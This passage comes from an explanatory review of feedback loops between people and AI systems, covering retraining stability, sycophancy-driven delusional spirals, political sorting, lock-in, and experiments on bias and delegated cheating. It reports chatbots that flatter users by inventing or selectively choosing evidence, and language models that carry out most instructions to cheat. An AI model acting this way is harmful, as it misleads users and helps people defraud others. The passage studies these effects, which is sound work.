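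Under these conditions, each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If ε is 0.2 and β is three times γ, that factor is at most 0.6, so less than 8 per cent of the distance remains after five retrainings. For squared error, a common loss, β equals γ, so the condition becomes ε < 1, as in the loan example.

The proof requires a loss shaped like a steep-sided bowl with a single bottom. For a loss that slopes but doesn't curve, Perdomo and colleagues constructed a case in which retraining moves the model's parameter back and forth between 1 and −1 forever, however small the sensitivity. The losses of large neural networks generally don't have the required shape, so the theorem offers no guarantee for language models. It also assumes that the same model always produces the same reaction, so it doesn't cover people whose trust in a model grows over the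 years.

Retraining can still converge when the condition fails. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender with data on 18,357 people, who could adjust three features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look safer. Retraining converged within a few rounds at low sensitivities but not at high ones. Of the sensitivities they tried, only 0.01 met the theorem's condition, but retraining also converged for at least one other.

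A loop can stabilize at a bad outcome. When the loan example settles at 20, the bank's predictions are exactly right, but they cause half the defaults. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a worse case, in which retraining converges to the model with the highest possible error on the data it produces. Checking only whether the model has stopped changing would miss such problems.

### A chatbot that agrees with its user

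A loop within a conversation can run without retraining the chatbot, because the chatbot responds to what the user has just said. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether flattery could mislead even a user who reasons perfectly from what she believes about the chatbot. Their simulated user is Bayesian, meaning she assigns a probability to each possibility and revises it by the rules of probability when she gets new evidence.

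In their example, she wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. They are safe, but she starts out giving each possibility a 50 per cent chance. Each round of conversation has four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion, which the simulation draws at random from her current belief. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are safe, she voices that opinion 70 per cent of the time.
2. The chatbot privately collects two pieces of evidence, such as news headlines. Each favours the truth with probability 3/5 and the falsehood with probability 2/5.
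3. The chatbot chooses a reply. With probability π (pi), the sycophancy rate, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, and invents evidence if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user revises her belief, and the next round begins.

The chatbot isn't trying to convince her of anything in particular. For a realistic value of π, Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found rates of 50 to 70 per cent in a range of leading models.

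A naive user thinks the chatbot is always impartial, so she assumes that a report of danger is 3/5 likely if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 likely if they are safe. Each report of danger therefore multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5, and each report of safety divides them by 1.5, cancelling one report of danger. If she starts at even odds, 11 more reports of danger than of safety make her 98.9 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous (about 86 to 1), and 12 more make her over 99 per cent sure (about 130 to 1). Chandra and colleagues counted a conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral if she became at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each sycophancy rate from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1.

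The loop comes from the first step. At a sycophancy rate of 0.8, a user who is evenly divided gets a reply favouring the truth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 52 per cent of the time. If chance then gives her three more misleading replies than accurate ones, her belief in the truth falls to 23 per cent. She now mostly voices the false opinion, and the share of replies favouring the truth drops to 30 per cent. The chatbot still follows the same rule, but her messages have changed its replies. The same process can instead strengthen her belief in the truth, so the simulated users split into two confident camps.

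With an impartial chatbot, spirals were very rare. They became significantly more common at a sycophancy rate of just 0.1, and half of the users spiralled at a rate of 1. At that rate, the replies contain no information about vaccines, so the outcome depends on which opinions the user happens to voice early on. A calculation from the model's rules implies that about 31 per cent of users would spiral at a rate of 0.5 if the conversations could continue indefinitely.

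An invented report can mislead people without flattering them, so Chandra and colleagues also ran a control chatbot that hallucinated at random. Some naive users still spiralled because they mistook noise for evidence, but the flattering chatbot caused significantly more spirals at every sycophancy rate above 0. If every reply is a random invention, about 23 per cent of users should cross the threshold within 100 rounds, compared with the 50 per cent who did when every reply was flattering. The difference comes from the feedback loop, since the random chatbot's errors don't depend on what the user believes.

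### Truthful answers and warnings

Chandra and colleagues then restricted the flattering chatbot to true statements, though it could still choose which of the two pieces of evidence to report. Fewer naive users spiralled, but the number still rose with the sycophancy rate.

A chatbot can mislead a user even if everything it says is true. Both pieces of evidence favour the truth 36 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6). In the other 64 per cent of rounds, a chatbot that always flatters can find something true that supports a false opinion. When the user voices the correct opinion, it can support her 84 per cent of the time. While she is undecided, the evidence still helps her on balance. But once her belief in the truth drops below about 29 per cent, she voices the false opinion so often that most replies support it. If conversations had no length limit, about 15 per cent of naive users would eventually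 spiral with this chatbot, compared with 50 per cent if it could invent evidence.

The other remedy was a warning that tells the user how the chatbot chooses its replies, but not how often it flatters. This informed user starts by treating all sycophancy rates as equally likely, and learns the rate along with the facts about vaccines. Informed users spiralled much less often than naive ones, but when the true rate was between 0.1 and 0.5, they still spiralled significantly more often than users of an impartial chatbot. At 0.6 and above, spirals became less common again, because the user could tell that the chatbot agreed with nearly everything she said. She then discounted its replies, so her belief stayed close to 50 per cent and she learned little about vaccines.

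A warning can't protect the user completely, because a chatbot that flatters only sometimes still provides real evidence, which she would lose by ignoring it. If she gives its reports the weight they deserve on average, an unlucky run of them can still mislead her. Chandra and colleagues compare this to Bayesian persuasion, a result in economics in which a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

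The two remedies also work badly together. Informed users spiralled more often with the flattering chatbot that made only true statements than with the one that invented evidence. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truths leave fewer statistical traces, which makes the flattery harder to detect. Restricting a chatbot to true statements may therefore help users who trust it but harm those who have learned to be suspicious.

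These are simulation results, although Chandra and colleagues report that the general pattern doesn't depend much on the numbers they chose. Those numbers do affect the threshold for spiralling, which rises from 12 net misleading reports to 17 for a user who starts out 90 per cent sure that vaccines are safe. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) describes a similar split with a different mathematical model. In this model, a user's opinion can settle in either of two states, one of them delusional, depending on factors such as the user's love of flattery and the quality of the sources.

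The model of Chandra and colleagues leaves out much of what might stop a spiral, since its user can't ask a doctor, read a newspaper or close the chat. At a sycophancy rate of 0.5, a user who is almost certain of the falsehood gets a misleading reply 70 per cent of the time and an accurate one 30 per cent of the time, so misleading replies outnumber accurate ones by an average of 0.4 per reply. If an honest outside source is right 60 per cent of the time, its accurate reports outnumber its misleading ones by an average of 0.2 per report. The user would need two outside reports for every reply to stop the false belief from getting stronger. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a week can easily get that many, but someone who talks to it all night probably can't.

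Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal user as an upper limit on how well people can resist a sycophantic chatbot. This limit applies only to people who, like the ideal user, have no other sources and can't leave. Real users may also be more vulnerable than the ideal user, because some enjoy flattery and seek it out. The simulated rates therefore don't estimate how many people will become deluded. The chat logs that Mehta and colleagues analyzed are consistent with users and chatbots influencing each other, but they don't show that users revise their beliefs by the model's rules.

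### Political sorting

The chatbot in these simulations never learns from its users, but the competing models in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) learn from the people who choose them. If conservatives prefer one model and liberals another, their feedback may push the models further apart, and each model may then attract an even more one-sided audience.

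This loop needs three links: people's politics must influence which model they choose, their feedback must change the model's politics, and that change must affect later choices. For the first link, Törnberg and colleagues use an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose xAI's Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Anthropic's Claude, even when the researchers paid them for accurate answers.

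One test of how feedback changes models used pairs of initially identical models, trained on simulated feedback derived from opinion surveys. One copy's audience was 90 per cent Democrats and the other's was 90 per cent Republicans. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the copies chose different answers 12 to 41 per cent of the time, depending on the model family. Random variation in training may explain some of this, but the average difference leaned in the expected political direction in every run. In a smaller test with a single run per condition, the copies differed on 32 per cent of questions when each learned from its own audience, and on 4 per cent when both learned from the general population.

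Törnberg and colleagues then combined these links in an agent-based model, a simulation in which many individuals follow simple rules. The simulation has 5,000 users with fixed political positions from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and four AI models that start near the centre. Users tend to choose an AI model close to their own position, and α (alpha) sets how strong this tendency is. Each AI model then moves 5 per cent of the way towards the average position of its users, while a correction called regularisation pulls it 1 per cent of the way back towards the centre.

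Suppose one model is at 0.1 and the four positions average zero. With α = 4, that model's audience averages about 0.16. The model moves 0.05 × (0.16 − 0.1) = 0.003 to the right and regularisation pulls it back by 0.001, leaving it at 0.102. In the next round it attracts a slightly more right-wing audience. With α = 2, its audience averages only about 0.08, so the model drifts back towards the centre. It also drifts back with α = 4 if regularisation is five times as strong.

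The full simulation with α = 4 turned small initial differences into lasting ones, and the models mostly kept their original order from left to right. When Törnberg and colleagues shuffled the feedback so that models no longer learned from their own users, the separation largely disappeared. This shows that the loop caused the separation in the simulation, but it doesn't prove in general when models separate. Törnberg and colleagues found the boundary between growth and decline by trying different parameter values.

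Nobody has measured which side of that boundary real users are on. In the experiment's paid task, the choices of Republicans and Democrats differed by 19.9 percentage points. That implies an α of about 4 if people perceived only a small political difference between the models, but about 2 if they perceived a difference twice as large. By the calculation above, the loop would grow in the first case and fade in the second. Törnberg and colleagues also haven't tested whether people would respond to the differences that feedback creates, so the third link is still an assumption.

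### The lock-in hypothesis

When everyone consults the same model, there are no separate models to drift apart, but an error in that model can spread to all of its users. According to the lock-in hypothesis of Qiu and colleagues, an AI system learns people's beliefs, repeats them back and learns them again, until almost everyone holds the same belief, which may be false.

The model's threshold, (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1, comes from double counting. Everyone in the model estimates an unknown quantity from their own noisy measurements. The AI combines the users' estimates and broadcasts the result. The users treat it as independent evidence, although it already contains their earlier estimates. The AI then learns from their increased confidence.

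Suppose an AI has 100 users and gives each user's estimate a weight of 0.11, and each user gives the AI's estimate the same weight. A measurement by one user reaches all the others through the AI, and each pass through this loop multiplies its total weight across the group by 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21. After 50 passes, the group gives it almost 14,000 times the weight of a new measurement, so chance errors in early measurements outweigh the new evidence that keeps arriving. With weights of 0.09, each pass multiplies the total weight by 0.81, so each repetition adds less than the last. The group still counts each measurement about five times and becomes overconfident, but in the long run it counts them all equally, so its estimate approaches the truth.

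Under these assumptions, Qiu and colleagues proved that the users' chance of eventually reaching the truth is 1 at or below the threshold and 0 above it. A more general version of the theorem covers any network of people and AI systems. In that version, the weights form a table, or matrix, and the outcome depends on whether its spectral radius, roughly its long-run growth factor, exceeds 1. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* derives a similar threshold for errors that spread among people and return to an AI system through retraining.

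The basic model makes the strong assumptions that nobody checks facts or notices the double counting, and that the AI has no knowledge independent of people. Group size may also matter less than the formula suggests because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. If the AI divides a total weight of 1 equally among its users, (N − 1)λ₁ is always 1, and the threshold depends only on λ₂. Lock-in would then require users to trust the AI's estimate more than their own. Developers can reduce the double counting by training models to discount repeated reports, as in the simulated loop of *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*.

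Qiu and colleagues also simulated lock-in with language models. One hundred copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Nano held opinions on a topic from a Reddit debate forum and repeatedly consulted another copy, which the researchers presented as an expert. The supposed expert got its views from the group. Opinions converged near one end of the scale on all four topics tested. But no new evidence entered the discussion, so the simulation couldn't show whether evidence would have changed the final view.

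For evidence from real users, they analyzed WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 people and ChatGPT models over a year. If the hypothesis is right, people's messages should become less varied after a switch to a model trained on newer human data. The main measure, the diversity of moral, political and religious ideas, turned downward at all three switches they could test. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity, but only two were statistically significant, and neither was the main measure. Over the whole year, the main measure fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

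Qiu and colleagues call these results early-stage evidence, and a new model version may change how people write for many reasons. The logs also don't establish that the newer models had learned narrower views from their users, so the part of the loop that runs from users back to models remains an assumption. People may also converge when they learn something true, so a loss of diversity doesn't necessarily mean they are locked into a falsehood.

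### Populations that depend on each other

Feedback can also affect whether people and AI systems survive. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI lineages, which are families of systems that share the same weights and infrastructure. A lineage can use its resources to help people or to copy itself. Because its members share infrastructure, one failure can disable many of them at once, and people then restore some of them. If people mostly restore the systems that helped them, helping makes a lineage more likely to recover. Natural selection can then favour helping even though it slows copying between failures.

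When AI can also grow without people, this loop can amplify either growth or decline in the human population. A larger population can restore more AI systems, so AI lineages benefit more from helping people, and their help lets the population grow further. If the population shrinks, it can restore fewer systems, so selection favours less help and the population may shrink faster.

If AI systems can't recover without people, the loop has some damping, because fewer people restore fewer systems and AI then does less harm. Lo and Zhao prove that, under their assumptions, this prevents AI from driving the human population to zero. The protection depends on AI systems continuing to need people, and selection may favour lineages that learn to restore themselves. People may also stop checking which systems deserve restoration, because the burden falls on the person who checks while everyone shares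 the benefit.

The proofs assume that AI systems that prioritise copying themselves harm people, and that this harm grows as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. These assumptions largely determine how much help people need to survive, and Lo and Zhao find that people can need more help than natural selection favours.

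## Experiments on how AI changes people's judgement

In the lock-in model, whether a group reaches the truth depends partly on how much weight its members give to an AI system's estimates. Researchers can measure this influence by randomly assigning people to AI systems with different biases. Most of these experiments examine only how AI affects people, but one also examined how the AI picked up its bias from the people whose answers trained it.

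### A bias that passes through a network

Glickman and Sharot ran an experiment in which people judged whether sets of faces looked more sad or more happy. It was part of a series with 1,401 participants. First, 50 people saw each set for half a second and called 53 per cent of the sets sad, when the correct figure was 50 per cent. A network trained on their answers called 65 per cent sad. Then 50 new people judged 150 sets alone and called 49.9 per cent sad. They went on to judge 300 more, and after each answer they saw the network's answer and could change their own.

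The main measure was the first answer in each trial, which people gave before they saw the network's answer to that set. On average, they now called 56.3 per cent of the sets sad. The share rose from 50.7 per cent in the first block of 50 trials to 61.4 per cent in the last. The network's earlier answers had therefore changed how people judged new faces, so they were not just copying it.

The loop gain of about 2 in this experiment is the product of two effects. The network amplified the first group's lean about fivefold, from 3.1 points to 15.3, and the third group took on about 42 per cent of the network's lean. By the last block, the third group had taken on about 75 per cent, which would make the gain 3.7. The gain therefore depends on how long people work with the system.

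The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. Suppose people call an ambiguous set of faces sad 53 times out of 100. If the network has to give one answer each time, it matches 53 of those labels by always answering "sad", but only about 50 by answering "sad" at random 53 per cent of the time. Training rewards matching the labels, so the network learns to always give the answer chosen by a slight majority. When the faces are clearly happy and people label them correctly, answering "sad" doesn't match more labels.

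Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation with three sets of labels, all of which leaned about 3 points towards sad. When 97 per cent of the labels were accurate, the network also leaned 3 points. The participants' own labels, only 63 per cent of which were accurate, produced a lean of 15 points. Random labels produced a lean of 50 points, meaning the network classified every set of faces as sad. Human errors can therefore make an AI system more biased even if most of the errors cancel out. A system that reported how divided people were, instead of picking one answer, could avoid this exaggeration.

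Practice without AI, by contrast, reduced people's lean. The first group called 56.7 per cent of the sets sad in its first block but only 51.9 per cent in later blocks. The third group also started with a small lean, which disappeared before the group began working with the network. This is a form of damping, and it means the timing of data collection matters. If the researchers had trained the network only on the first group's later answers, the lean in its training data would have been 1.9 points instead of 3.1.

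Glickman and Sharot do not report a second pass, but the bias might grow faster in one than the first pass suggests, because a company would probably record people's final answers. Participants changed their answer in 33 per cent of the trials in which the network disagreed with them, and the 56.3 per cent figure leaves out those changes. But people who follow a network also become more consistent, which would leave a new network less noise to exploit. More practice without AI between passes could also reduce the bias.

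### The effect of calling something AI

Glickman and Sharot repeated the experiment with people in place of the network. A new group studied the first group's answers and then judged new sets alone. They called 54.8 per cent of the new sets sad, which was not significantly more than the first group did. Another 50 people then saw this group's answers in the same way others had seen the network's. In two more versions, the researchers mislabelled the source, presenting the network's answers as another participant's or people's answers as an AI system's.

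| Answers shown | Stated source | Average rise in "sad" answers over baseline | Share of answers changed after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| Network's | Another person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People's | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People's | Another person | 0.9 points (not significant) | 11% |

Participants were two to three times as likely to change an answer if they thought the disagreement came from an AI system. Both the stated source and the answers themselves affected how much bias they learned.

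Dividing each rise by the first group's lean of 3.1 points gives gains of about 2.1, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.3, from the top row to the bottom. With 50 people in each group, these figures are imprecise. For example, when participants thought the network was a person, the confidence interval for the rise was 2 to 6 points, so the gain could be below 1 or close to 2. The difference between the first and last rows is clearer. The bias grew when it passed through a network that people knew to be AI, and largely faded when it passed only through people.

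### Accurate advice and everyday images

Working with an accurate AI can also make people more accurate. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. They worked in turn with an accurate algorithm, an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points, and one that made random errors. The biased algorithm raised their own estimates by about 2 points, while the accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. In longer follow-up experiments with 50 people each, the bias in people's estimates reached 5.0 points with the biased algorithm, and their average error fell by 3.6 points with the accurate one.

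Participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was equal. People who try to allow for an AI system's bias may therefore correct too little, because they don't notice how much of it they have absorbed.

The dot experiment also suggests that the gain varies widely between tasks. People took on about 8 per cent of the algorithm's bias in the main experiment and about 20 per cent in the longer one. Even if an AI system amplified people's bias fivefold, as the face network did, the gain would be about 0.4 at the first rate and about 1 at the second.

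In their third experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, for portraits of financial managers, and 85 per cent of the images showed White men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, looked at some of the generated images for 1.5 seconds at a time, and then chose again. They picked White men 32 per cent of the time before seeing the images and 38 per cent afterwards. In a comparison group that looked at abstract patterns, the figure went from 28 to 27 per cent. This shows that even brief exposure to a public product's output can influence people, but the experiment did not feed participants' choices back into the image generator.

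### Reinforcing and reversing stereotypes

AI can also push people away from a stereotype. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in four experiments with 782 people. Participants looked at photographs of young White men and women and chose character traits that matched their first impressions. Earlier volunteers had rated how strongly they associated each trait with men or women. Participants first chose alone, then with recommendations that they believed came from an AI system analysing the photographs. The researchers had actually prepared all the recommendations in advance so that they could control the bias exactly.

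Every group started by choosing more stereotypically male traits for men than for women. Recommendations that fitted the stereotypes increased this difference, and recommendations that contradicted them reversed it. The same happened when OpenAI's GPT-3.5 turned the traits into short character descriptions. Neutral descriptions removed the bias in one experiment, but when the researchers gave GPT-3.5 more freedom in its wording, people chose the neutral traits less often and some bias remained.

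In the second experiment, participants' bias was 46 per cent as large as the bias in the recommendations when the recommendations supported stereotypes, and 29 per cent as large when they challenged them. Allan and colleagues conclude that stereotypes spread more easily than challenges to them. However, part of the difference arose because participants already leaned towards the stereotypes, so the challenging recommendations had to cancel that lean before they could produce one in the other direction. When judging men, participants accepted challenging recommendations less often than reinforcing ones, which is better evidence for the conclusion. When judging women, they accepted both equally often.

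The recommendations stayed on the screen while participants chose, so the experiments can't show whether participants changed their opinions or just followed a convenient suggestion. Allan and colleagues warn that biased AI could trigger "vicious cycles", but they tested only its influence on people.

People may also resist a bias once it becomes obvious. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* describes hiring experiments in which participants copied a moderately biased system's racial preferences almost exactly and resisted only when the bias was extreme. A feedback loop with this pattern would amplify the bias most while it was still hard to see, and people would start correcting it late. But the experiments cover only the system's effect on people's choices, not how those choices might then affect the system.

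### Errors that remain after the advice stops

An earlier study, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), tested whether people keep making an AI system's errors when they go back to working alone. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from images of tissue. A sample was positive if it contained more dark cells than light ones, or the reverse for half the participants. A supposed AI system gave correct advice on most samples but was always wrong when 40 per cent of the cells were dark and 60 per cent light.

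The second of three experiments had 199 participants. Those with AI advice misclassified 35 per cent of the 40/60 samples, compared with 6 per cent for those working alone. After the advice stopped, the error rates were 18 and 5 per cent, so a little under half of the extra errors remained. People who had worked with the AI were also more likely to classify new, evenly balanced samples in the direction of its error, although it had never advised them on such samples.

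The third experiment showed even less recovery. The error rate fell from 37 per cent with advice to 33 per cent without it, which was not a statistically significant decline. Doing the task alone first did little to prevent errors later. Another group that started this way made errors on only 7 per cent of the 40/60 samples, but on 37 per cent once they received advice. Across both groups, about 81 per cent of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the advice.

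Vicente and Matute give two possible explanations. People may have learned a false rule from the AI, or they may have stopped looking closely and needed time to start again. If they only needed time, their errors should have fallen as they worked alone. In the third experiment, they made about as many errors in the second half of the unassisted trials as in the first, which fits a learned rule better. But each phase had only 40 trials, and attention could take longer than that to recover.

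### Chatbots that take the user's side

The face network pushed everyone towards the same answer. A sycophantic chatbot instead adapts its replies to what each user says, and strengthens the opinion that user already holds.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how common this behaviour was. The study, a preprint from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon universities, later appeared in *Science*. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a dispute. Readers had voted that the writer was at fault in every post selected, but the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time on average.

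In the first of two experiments, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed their actions or agreed with the Reddit verdict against them. Those who read the sycophantic reply rated themselves about 2 points more in the right on a 7-point scale, and were about 1.5 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds, and the corresponding differences were about 1 point and 0.5 points. Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, which may explain part of the effect.

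Because the comparison replies in the first experiment sided against the user, some of the difference may come from the criticism instead of the flattery. In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking a side. After a single conversation, those who used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used the neutral one. This doesn't refute the finding of Cheng and colleagues, who measured different outcomes, but it suggests that results may depend on what researchers compare flattery with.

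Flattery can also affect factual judgements. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule while using a chatbot. A popular chatbot's default behaviour made them more confident but brought them no closer to the right answer, much as if they had received only evidence that confirmed their guesses. This result resembles what Chandra and colleagues saw in simulated users, who treated flattering replies as real evidence.

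Cheng and colleagues also found that participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. These preferences could make AI more sycophantic if developers train models on them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Neither team trained a new model on these preferences and gave it to the participants to use.

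### Repeated conversations

A feedback loop may need many conversations to have a visible effect. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) followed 992 people who asked a chatbot for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group used a chatbot that had no record of earlier days. A second group used one that received a summary of all their earlier conversations, and a third used one that received a profile based on a survey they had completed beforehand.

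The memory condition helps in studying feedback loops because memory lets what a person says one day affect what the chatbot says the next. If this loop were strong, people in this group should have changed faster than people whose chatbot started afresh each day.

In every group, people felt closer to the chatbot over time, rated it as more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. On most measures, personalisation did not strengthen these effects. Neither kind significantly increased the growth in closeness or made people accept more of the chatbot's impossible suggestions in a test of overreliance. The two personalised chatbots also had less success with their advice on the first day. The one with memory had no stored memories yet, so Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its instructions may have caused this difference.

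One possible sign of a loop was that the number of personal disclosures in people's messages rose faster with memory (by about 0.25 per session) than without personalisation (by about 0.16), as would be expected if the AI remembering one disclosure encouraged the next. But the analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests, and the overall difference between the two groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

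People in the memory group and the group without personalisation also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The survey group did not show this decline. Akbulut and colleagues speculate that a chatbot drawing on a ready-made profile felt more like a machine and therefore less like a substitute for a person.

Akbulut and colleagues attribute several of the changes to repeated exposure, but every participant used a chatbot. Without a comparison group that didn't use one, the study can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of thinking about relationships and answering similar questions every day. It does show that most of the changes did not require personalisation.

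In a longer study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people took part for three weeks. One group used no AI, and the others discussed personal matters every second day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. On a 7-point scale, users of the sycophantic chatbot came 0.37 points closer than users of the neutral one to preferring AI over friends and family for advice. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people. The study found no significant difference in intellectual humility.

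These effects matter partly because friends can dampen a loop by disagreeing. In a separate study of 592 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one sycophantic conversation made people feel less need to discuss the matter further. It also made them expect that feeling understood by a friend, partner or relative would take more effort. If people talk to others less as a result, they will hear fewer objections.

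The three-week results provide little evidence of a loop that keeps growing. People shifted towards asking AI for advice early on, and the shift persisted. They felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, but measures such as their mood and certainty after each conversation stayed flat or fell slightly. This pattern fits better with each conversation renewing the effect than with the effect building on itself. However, the test was incomplete because the researchers erased the chat history after every conversation, which removed one way the effect could have grown.

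### From a short task to a lasting change

Most of the experiments on bias and sycophancy took place in a single session. Random assignment makes them good evidence that the AI caused the change they measured, but they can't show how much of that change will remain a week later. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the effect lasts. Vicente and Matute describe the influence they found as long-term, but a single session can't establish that.

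How long an effect lasts can matter more than its initial size. Suppose a weekly session with a biased AI system adds 6 points to a person's bias. If 10 per cent of the bias remains by the next session, the total measured after each session will level off at 6 ÷ (1 − 0.1), or about 6.7 points. If 80 per cent remains, it will level off at 30 points. A one-session experiment would find 6 points in both cases.

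Real work may reduce the bias because people see the results of their decisions. A doctor who follows bad advice may learn from a later test that the diagnosis was wrong, while participants in an online task often have nothing at stake and see no later result. But people may also use the same system for years on questions that matter more to them than the colour of cells. The short tasks could therefore overestimate or underestimate the lasting effect.

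Researchers could test whether the effects last by withdrawing the AI after several weeks and testing people again a month later, alongside a group that had never used it. To test the whole loop, they would also need to train a new model on the participants' answers and give it to the same people. A comparison group would receive a model trained in the same way on answers from people who had not used AI. If the first group's bias grew faster, the difference would measure how much the feedback added to it.

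## Experiments on how AI changes the harm people can do

AI can increase the harm people do by making them better at something harmful or more willing to try it. Suppose 20 people attempt a fraud and one attempt in ten succeeds, resulting in two frauds. If AI doubles the success rate, there will be four, and if it also doubles the number of people who try, there will be eight. Most experiments measure either ability or willingness. To find a feedback loop, researchers would also have to measure whether using the AI changes what people attempt next.

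### Effective capability and its baseline

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes what a person can do with AI as effective capability, which depends on three things:

effective capability = f(user's skill, AI's capability, outside access).

Outside access includes the tools, materials and information the person can get. Nobody has worked out the function f, and its value does not necessarily rise when the AI improves. A chatbot that explains how to open a lock adds little for a locksmith, who already knows how, or for someone who has no tools.

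An AI system's uplift depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a novice can solve 2 out of 100 problems alone, 10 with a search engine and 15 with a chatbot. The chatbot's uplift is 13 problems over no help but only 5 over the search engine. The smaller figure is more useful for deciding whether to restrict the chatbot, because people would still have the search engine. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support. For example, a chatbot that confidently gives wrong instructions could leave a novice worse off than the search engine would.

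### Delegating a task that rewards cheating

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports a series of experiments that used a die-roll game to study people's willingness to cheat. In the first experiment, 597 people watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result. They earned one cent for every point reported, whatever the die had shown. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported only sixes earned 60.

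Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple program report them. Those who used the program instructed it in one of three ways, and the vaguer the instruction, the fewer of them were honest.

| How participants made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
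| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second experiment, with 801 people, one group again had to report the rolls themselves, while the others could choose whether to delegate. About half of those with the choice delegated, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

A participant who cheats by writing rules has to state that a roll of 1 should count as a 6. Someone using the dial only has to express an interest in profit, and the program works out which rolls to misreport. Köbis and colleagues argue that this makes cheating easier because people don't have to see themselves as dishonest. They compare it to ride-sharing algorithms that, with the goal of maximizing profit, urged drivers to relocate, creating an artificial shortage that raised fares. A person who wants money can therefore give a machine a vague goal that leads it to cheat,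 without anyone describing the dishonest act.

The dial result may overstate how many people intended to lie. Only one of the seven settings counted as honest, so people who set the dial at random would have been counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time. Others may have chosen a middle setting without thinking of it as a request to lie. The drop in honesty from 95 to 75 per cent among people who wrote rules is smaller but harder to dismiss, because the dishonest rules stated the lie outright.

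It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from AI. A manager who tells a salesman to meet his target "whatever it takes" can deny having asked for fraud. No participant in these experiments used a dial to instruct a human. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment without AI, in which people who chose someone to divide money for them tended to pick whoever would give away the least.

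### Agents that carry out dishonest requests

In a third experiment, Köbis and colleagues compared human and AI agents by having 390 people write instructions for both in ordinary language. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and participants didn't ask AI agents to cheat significantly more than human agents. In a later experiment about declaring income for tax, people wanted human agents to declare slightly more of their income (85.0 per cent on average) than AI agents (82.9 per cent).

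The agents' responses differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though they lost money by refusing. Four language models carried out about 95 per cent of these instructions in the die-roll game and about 60 per cent in the tax game, where the tax went to the Red Cross.

Participants classed 55 of their 390 die-roll instructions to AI agents, or 14 per cent, as requests for full cheating. At that rate, 100 people delegating the task would make 14 such requests. Human agents would carry out about 4 to 6 of them and AI agents about 13, so cheating would at least double even if no one became more dishonest. The effect is mainly on ability, because replacing human agents with compliant software removes the refusals that dampen the harm from people who already want to cheat.

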